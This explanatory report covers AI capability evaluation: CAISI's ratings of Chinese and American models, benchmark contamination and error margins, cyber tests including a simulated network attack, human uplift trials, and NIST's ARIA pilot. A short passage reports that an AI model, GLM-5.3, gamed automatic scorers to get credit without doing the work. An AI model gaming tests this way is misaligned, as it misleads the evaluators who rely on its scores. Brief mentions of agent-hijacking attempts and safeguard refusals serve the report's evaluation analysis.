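Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds on every task by e (about 2.7).

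CAISI fitted this statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Because the method estimates the difficulty of every task, it can also estimate how an AI model would do on tasks it wasn't given. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the 32% in the table from those results.

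The ratings use a more familiar scale, similar to chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. One unit of θ is worth 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174 points. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time.

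The effect of the 460-point gap depends on how hard the task is. Where DeepSeek V4 succeeds 90% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice. If DeepSeek V4 succeeds only 5% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is about 43%. Tests on which every model scores above 90%, such as the three mathematics competitions, therefore do little to separate strong models, and researchers call them saturated.

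CAISI's margins for the ratings are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 is 460 ± 40 points, and the odds differ by a factor of 11 to 18.

To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's rating against its release date and finds when the best American models had the same rating as the model being tested. DeepSeek V4 had about the same rating as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The top American rating had risen by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so a 28-point margin of sampling error amounts to only about half a month. A serious challenge to the eight-month estimate would need another basis, such as the choice of tests.

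### Two months or eight

DeepSeek had published its own comparison with American models. CAISI says that on the benchmarks the company selected, DeepSeek V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quotes DeepSeek as conceding in its technical paper a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", longer than the two months its tables suggest. Independent testing put the lag at eight months, which is still longer than DeepSeek's stated estimate, but by less than the tables alone would suggest.

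Three of the nine benchmarks account for most of the difference. DeepSeek V4 was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the other six, but it was 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, 34 behind on PortBench and 39 behind on the hacking puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are the held-out tests, so contamination is a possible explanation.

Contamination means that a model saw the test questions during training and can recall answers that it couldn't work out. A related problem arises when an agent can search the web during a test and find the answers there. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), a submission to NIST from the company that hosts many open-weight models, cites analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found directly in public sources, and performance fell by 15% without the leak. The 15% presumably applies only to the leaked questions, since getting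 all of them wrong would lower a model's overall score by only about 3 points. Leaks of that size could not produce a gap of 30 points, though heavier contamination in training might.

The scores don't prove that DeepSeek V4 had memorised public tests. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified test different skills, so a model may be good at fixing faults and bad at translating programs without having memorised anything. The hacking puzzles are also evidence against memorisation, because they come from a public platform, where contamination could have helped DeepSeek V4, yet they produced the largest gap. It is at least as likely that DeepSeek focused on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks test.

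The extra tests help a buyer whichever explanation is right. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed the model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI measured 42% on PortBench for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's description would have misled an agency that wanted to translate old software into a modern language.

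### Objections to the eight-month figure

A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that two of the tests with the largest gaps, PortBench and the hacking puzzles, were CAISI's own. The commenter preferred the explanation that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but also offered a "less-charitable reading", in which the US government finds that US models do best on benchmarks only it can run.

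PortBench is the only one of the three benchmarks that nobody outside the government can run. CAISI assembled the hacking benchmark from Arizona State University puzzles and describes it as public in its GLM-5.2 report. The ARC Prize Foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The commenter was right that a few tests matter a lot. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their domain, and PortBench made up half of another. On a simple count, these three of the nine tests carried half the weight, while the three mathematics tests together carried a fifth.

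Four tests in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report also appear in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, which included scores for GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 scored higher than GPT-5 on all four: 90% to 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 74% to 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 96% to 92% on SMT and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports. Still, a finding that the two models are about equal must depend on other tests, where DeepSeek V4 did worse. If CAISI had used only these four tests, it would have reported a shorter lag.

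The longer lag may still be right, since saturated public tests are poor evidence of a model's limits. But "eight months" applies to one mix of skills, and that mix has already changed. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, and added a second hacking test.

A single number for ability also hides differences between tests. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4, which should give it about three times the odds of solving any task. Yet DeepSeek V4 scored higher on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics. Its leads are small, but with those odds Opus 4.6 should not be behind on any test. The one-parameter model also assumes that a task is equally hard for every AI model. Contamination breaks this assumption, because a leaked task is easier for a model that has seen the answer.

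CAISI has dealt with part of the problem by fitting a separate scale for hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had an overall rating similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Its hacking rating matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old, and this shorter lag is the one that someone defending a hospital's network needs to know.

A government that wants its own companies to win has a stake in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The test results could support the claim that DeepSeek's models were behind, but not a general conclusion about foreign AI.

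CAISI has also published results that don't support this message. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and ability. In the December report, Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score of any model on SMT, ahead of GPT-5. Publishing these results is evidence against crude propaganda, though a subtler bias could still affect which questions CAISI asks.

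The set-up could also introduce bias. The Hacker News commenter worried that an evaluator might overlook bugs more readily with some models than with others. CAISI reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score, which shows that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the result doesn't show that CAISI's scaffold suited DeepSeek V4 on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where the model fell furthest behind.

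The best available check comes from another government. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on British hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as a model five months older. In a longer simulated attack, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the short tasks. CAISI found the same match with different tests.

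UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. Its tests cover only hacking, and it works closely with CAISI, so this isn't a fully independent check on the overall figure. It warns that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Results from both institutes give good support for a lag of roughly half a year, but the evidence for exactly eight months is much weaker.

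*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, summarises CAISI's result as a gap that is growing over time. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Even if the two institutes had measured the same subject, both could be right, because a gap can grow in points while it shrinks in months. If the frontier rises by 40 points a month, a follower eight months behind is 320 points behind. If the frontier then speeds up to 80 points a month and the follower closes to six months, the gap is 480 points. The gap in months is more useful to defenders who want to know how long they have to prepare.

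### When a difference is too small to count

According to CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 scored 43.8 ± 5.4. The ranges overlap, so the scores don't support ranking DeepSeek V4 above GLM-5.2.

The margins in this table are standard errors. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles, and the usual formula for a standard error, √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285), gives 2.9 percentage points, which matches the reported margin. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. The ratings in the DeepSeek V4 report have 95% intervals, so a reader who assumes that every "±" means the same thing will misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

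The standard error of the difference on PortBench is √(4.5² + 5.4²), or about 7 points, so the 95% range runs from DeepSeek V4 being 16 points better to GLM-5.2 being 12 points better. (Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the range.) Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0, beating GLM-5.2 by 19 points with a range of roughly 7 to 31, so the test does distinguish between those two models.

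These margins leave out errors from the test set-up, which can be larger. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower, while the standard errors for GLM-5.2 were about 1 point. CAISI's report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, the new hacking test, but a joint report with UK AISI later in July gives it 24%. Neither report explains the change. Different settings could account for it, and a buyer comparing two models from two reports might mistake such a change for progress.

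The report also covers safeguards and security. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI also tried 31 published methods of hijacking an agent, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The refusals are less reassuring than the hijacking result, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

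For its capability tests, CAISI used special versions of the American models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but a member of the public who tried the same hacking tasks on GPT-5.5 would get refusals that CAISI didn't.

### A simulated company network

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Before that date, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines an ordinary benchmark with an attack on a simulated network.

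The ExploitBench benchmark tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of that software, tries to build the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

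"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. The two most reliable models finished six and seven times out of ten. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate closely how often it would.

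A model must be very reliable to finish a long chain of steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 93% of steps would finish about one attempt in ten, while one that succeeds at 99% would finish more than seven in ten. A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap in ability. UK AISI also says it can't tell from its records of these runs whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan.

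The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They are cautious about claiming more because the test network had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The network's designers also built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have.

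Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests, so Kimi K3's overall hacking rating came from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the others. The result was also soon out of date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) that on 17 September CAISI published an assessment calling GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

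### NIST's advice to other testers

Most AI testing happens outside government, and NIST has tried to improve it with two publications. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks of language models and agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says it draws on the centre's work with American AI companies and is mainly for technical staff who run tests.

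The draft divides the work into three stages: evaluators should define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks to match, then set up and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, the fixed suite belongs to the first stage, the equal budgets and the reproduced score to the second, and the margins of error to the third. CAISI presents automated benchmarks as most useful to organisations short of time, money or expertise, and accepts that benchmarks can't answer every question.

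Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) came from researchers who study how reliably agents perform, which an average score can hide. NIST's list of the centre's releases still had no final version in December, but other institutes already use the draft. The international network of measurement institutes published its own guide to automated testing in July (NAAIMES, 2026), which refers readers to AI 800-2 for the special problems of testing agents. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is what policymakers most need.

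NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two things a benchmark score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test might have included.

The distinction changes the margin of error. If a model gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong every time it takes a 100-question test, its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty. But it might score higher or lower on a different 100 questions of the same kind, so its generalized accuracy is 50% give or take about 10 points. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME, which has 30 problems. The zero is reasonable for those 30 problems, but a model that could solve only 90% of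 such problems would still have about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

Policymakers nearly always want generalized accuracy, because they need to know how a model will perform on questions outside the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, warns that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even the margin of error for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger pool, and people who write benchmarks rarely pick questions at random.

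Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI's item response model is closely related. In tests with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave about the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. They require more assumptions than averaging, but testers can check some of these against the data.

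It also shows how consistent a model's answers are, which an average score does not. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to get a given table problem right every time or wrong every time, but their answers to the same logic problem varied more between attempts. A user could learn to avoid the kinds of table problem that a model can't do, but would have to check every answer about logic.

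On GPQA-Diamond, how hard a question was for the models had little to do with how hard its writer had said it was. UK AISI sorts its short hacking tasks by the human experience they require, from a novice to an expert with more than ten years in the field, but a model that solves an "expert" task may still fail at tasks a novice finds easy.

### Tests on data that nobody has published

A held-out test is useful only while its questions stay secret. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled, so their developers never saw the questions. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which sent the questions to servers outside its control. A company could keep the questions and train on them, which would favour the American models, though this is a possibility rather than a finding. CAISI could reduce the risk by replacing its questions regularly.

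NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has started a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that should bring in a steady supply of new tests. According to a road map dated 24 July (NIST, 2026), outside data providers submit datasets that nobody else can access, each with a useful task to perform on it. Developers submit models, NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring, and the provider learns which ones do the task best. NIST will publish the scores on a leaderboard, with model names and measures of uncertainty.

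According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Testing was due to begin in August. The data remain subject to the rules for controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is sensitive but not secret.

Besides preventing contamination, this arrangement helps with construct validity. A laboratory that submits its own images gets a measurement of the work it wants done, which a general science quiz can't provide. However, each result is narrow. NIST's *FAQs* caution that performance on the present tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tasks. NIST hopes for hundreds but launched with three, and had results from only one model. Developers' participation is also voluntary.

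A model can cheat even on secret data, because an automatic scorer checks only some sign of success, such as a program's correct output. A model that produces the sign without doing the work still gets credit. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a recent case from tests by the security company Irregular.

A model that exploits flaws in a test can considerably inflate its rating. Suppose it can solve 40 of 100 equally hard tasks and gets credit for 10 more by exploiting a flaw. Its apparent odds of solving a task rise from 40:60 to 50:50, a factor of 1.5, which is worth about 70 points on CAISI's scale. At the pace of American progress in the DeepSeek V4 report, that would make the model look more than a month newer than it is. Adding questions wouldn't remove the error, because the model could exploit the same flaw in those too, so testers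 have to look at how it got its answers.

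## Whether test scores predict what people do with AI

In most of the tests that CAISI and UK AISI publish, a model works alone on a task and receives a score. Policymakers want to know what will happen once people use the model, and CAISI's own staff treat predicting this from test results as an open problem. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, asks how well "pre-deployment evaluations predict post-deployment functionality, risk, and impacts".

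A test score may predict only one of functionality, impact and risk. A model that does well on software tests may write working code for its users (functionality) while their employers release no more software than before (impact). Its score also gives little indication of whether thieves will use the same skill (risk).

Keller and colleagues describe two ways evaluators can claim more than their evidence supports. The first, a failure of construct validity, is to name the wrong ability, for instance by reporting a result about mathematical reasoning after measuring accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The second is to measure the right ability but assume without justification that it carries over to other settings. They add that many evaluations have no baseline, such as doctors' accuracy for comparison with a diagnostic tool's, so readers can't tell whether the AI improves on what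 people already do.

### From exam questions to a laboratory bench

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a test of laboratory technique, and experts agree that the test covers the subject well. The score is then a valid measure of what the model knows. As with DualChem, though, it doesn't show that an untrained person could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

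As in the simulated network attack, small drops in accuracy compound over many steps. If a beginner relies on the model for ten decisions and its accuracy is 90%, all ten pieces of advice are right about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the beginner's vague questions lower the accuracy to 70%, the figure falls to about 3%. In practice, people would correct some of the model's mistakes, which would raise both figures, but they would also make mistakes of their own in the physical work.

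Testers can make a benchmark more like real work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tests models on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. For each decision, the model gets the records that existed at the time and must commit to the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Ordinary exam questions often contain such hints, because their wording indicates what to think about.

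LabBench is small, with one run per task, and GPT-6 Astra's score has a 95% range of 34% to 48%. Its criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, though a different experiment might sometimes have been just as good. The test also doesn't include the person who would do the lab work.

### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit all the participants first, then randomly assign some of them to use AI. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might choose AI, and their better results would be weak evidence of the model's effect. In the largest biology trial, an independent statistician assigned the groups at times fixed in advance, using random numbers from NIST's public Randomness Beacon, so that nobody could manipulate the assignment.

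The control group should have whatever people would use without AI, usually the ordinary internet. If it had nothing, researchers would credit the AI with help that a search engine could have given. Researchers must also keep the control group from using AI, which is difficult now that search engines display AI answers.

Participants should resemble the people in the claim, since a study of professors says little about what a novice could do with a model.

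A study's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures, and one that records only how fast people finish can miss a loss of comprehension. Anthropic had estimated from records of Claude conversations that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. But its *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which those with AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work.

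*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who worked on eight biology benchmarks at a computer. Such a study can show whether people score better on a test with a model's help, but not whether they would succeed in a laboratory.

Researchers then have to decide how many people to recruit. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

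n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk the researchers accept of finding a benefit that doesn't exist, and z₂ depends on how likely they want to be to detect a real one. If the risk is 5% and the chance of detection is 90%, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 8.6.

The study needs about 86 people per group to detect AI raising the success rate from 20% to 40%, but about 470 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. A doubling is harder to detect when success is rare, which matters because nearly everyone fails at the harmful tasks that worry governments most.

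Large studies can take so long that the AI they test is out of date before the results come out. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published six months later, in February 2026. At the pace of American progress reported in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report, the best model's odds of solving a given task rise about sevenfold in six months.

### NIST's draft and other guidance

NIST announced its draft guidance for these studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The draft is still open for comment and extends NIST's testing advice to a subject that AI 800-2 left out.

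Researchers outside NIST have already published advice on the same problems. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, borrow a framework of four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Applied to an uplift study, it asks:

- whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce;
- whether the AI caused the difference;
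- whether the tasks and outcomes measure what the study claims to measure;
- whether the result would hold for other people, settings and models.

They add a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

The last kind of validity is the hardest to achieve when models change every few months. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies. The solutions it describes include standard libraries of tasks and careful versioning of the test set-up. With both, a second team could repeat a study on a newer model and attribute a change in the result to the model.

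Researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. Even if better methods let a trial measure a 1.4-fold improvement precisely, policymakers would still have to decide whether that is too much.

### Experienced developers who worked more slowly with AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known uplift study of office work between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source software projects, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, so it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it.

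Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

Software benchmarks would have been misleading in the same way. GPT-5, released less than two months after the trial, fixed 63% of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified when CAISI tested it. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark checks whether a model's repair passes automated tests and doesn't measure how quickly an expert who knows the project would have made the same repair. A model that can fix a fault alone may still slow down a person who has to explain the problem, wait and check the answer.

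METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have changed how long either group took.

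METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and struggled to report how long a task had taken.

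Missing tasks can make a study understate the time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and doesn't change the time for the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the study includes only 20 such tasks out of 80, and the measured saving is 12.5%.

The 19% slowdown is still a sound result about 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to current tools. METR believes that developers gained more from AI by early 2026.

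In November 2026 METR reported a pilot with a different design. Participants all worked on the same task, speeding up a model-training script, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a 1.8-fold speed-up, meaning that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

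This design doesn't require anyone to give up AI, which should make recruitment easier, and participants can't hold back tasks. But it measures only how much better one model is than another, not how either compares with using no AI. It also covers a single task with an easily measured score, so it shares some of a benchmark's narrowness.

Even a good estimate for individual developers may not predict what their employers produce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose after adoption, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Firms chose when to adopt the tools,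 so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it measures something much closer to what an economic ministry cares about.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology that could be used to cause harm. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

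The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

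The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which had suggested that AI would help. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the control group's or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, for which the formula above gives 72 people per group. With a true rate of 6.6% in the control group, detecting a doubling would have required nearly 350 people per group.

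The AI group tended to do better on other outcomes. On one of the central tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

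Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to get good advice from the models or to recognise bad advice. Participants who used AI more didn't do better on the only task with enough successes to test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

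Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND later read the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examines a task that combined planning at a computer with hands-on lab work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at the planning stage, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the lab work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the lab work was 41% rather than 21%.

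Many of the bad plans followed wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, although better advice does not prove that it would. Their finding also partly supports the use of benchmarks. Because the failures at the planning stage came from the models, a benchmark that tested this stage with novices' own questions could have found them in days.

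Professional scientists report a similar divide. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, Scientific American) covers a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### NIST's trial with ordinary users

NIST has run one evaluation that tested the same AI applications both with scripts and with people. That evaluation, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, began in October 2024. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without giving away the plot.

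These harmless tasks were proxies for serious ones. An application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private or dangerous information, and one that fails to account for a nut allergy might also fail to account for other personal needs.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed set of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Trained annotators also read and judged the conversations.

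NIST converted all the answers to a 0-to-10 scale, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It published example scores for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

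NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each did a different task. Within each row, though, the kind of test made a large difference to the score. Application B scored better with the scripted prompts than with its users, while the meal planner scored far worse with the scripted prompts.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled normal use. The prompts were certainly odd, since all eight concerned one Fourth of July meal of hamburgers and hot dogs and asked in turn for versions that were vegetarian, under $50, safe for someone with a nut allergy and "the more raw, the better".

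The detailed scores allow a rough check of the first explanation. Annotators who read the field testers' conversations gave the meal planner 3.56, while the testers gave it 2.03, so users were indeed easier to please. But the annotators' score for field use was still far below the 6.30 they gave for the scripted prompts, so most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the prompts or the small samples.

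Users may be satisfied with an unsafe answer, because a person with an allergy may not recognise a dangerous ingredient in a recipe. Annotators have limits too. In 111 of their 964 judgements on risk, they couldn't determine whether an application had broken its rules.

The pilot showed that scripted tests and ordinary use of the same application can produce quite different results. It was too small and too early in its development to rank products, and the published scores have no margins of error. It also had no comparison group of people who planned meals or trips without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift.

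Mark Przybocki of NIST said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that later rounds of ARIA would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they could tolerate. NIST's publications list shows that the programme has since produced the pilot report of November 2025 and, in September 2026, a planning manual that describes the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never released the results of a separate ARIA red-teaming exercise from October 2024, reportedly because of political pressure. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification, so regulators couldn't have relied on it even if those results had been published.

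### Whether governments should wait for studies of use

These experiments support the strong claim that a government can learn about AI's effects only from studies of people using it. An official who relied on benchmarks in 2025 would have expected both the experienced developers and the laboratory novices to gain more from AI than they did.

The claim goes too far, partly because studies of use are also approximations. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which criminals attack real hospitals or novices make a dangerous virus, so researchers use volunteers and safe substitutes. In the biology trial, researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

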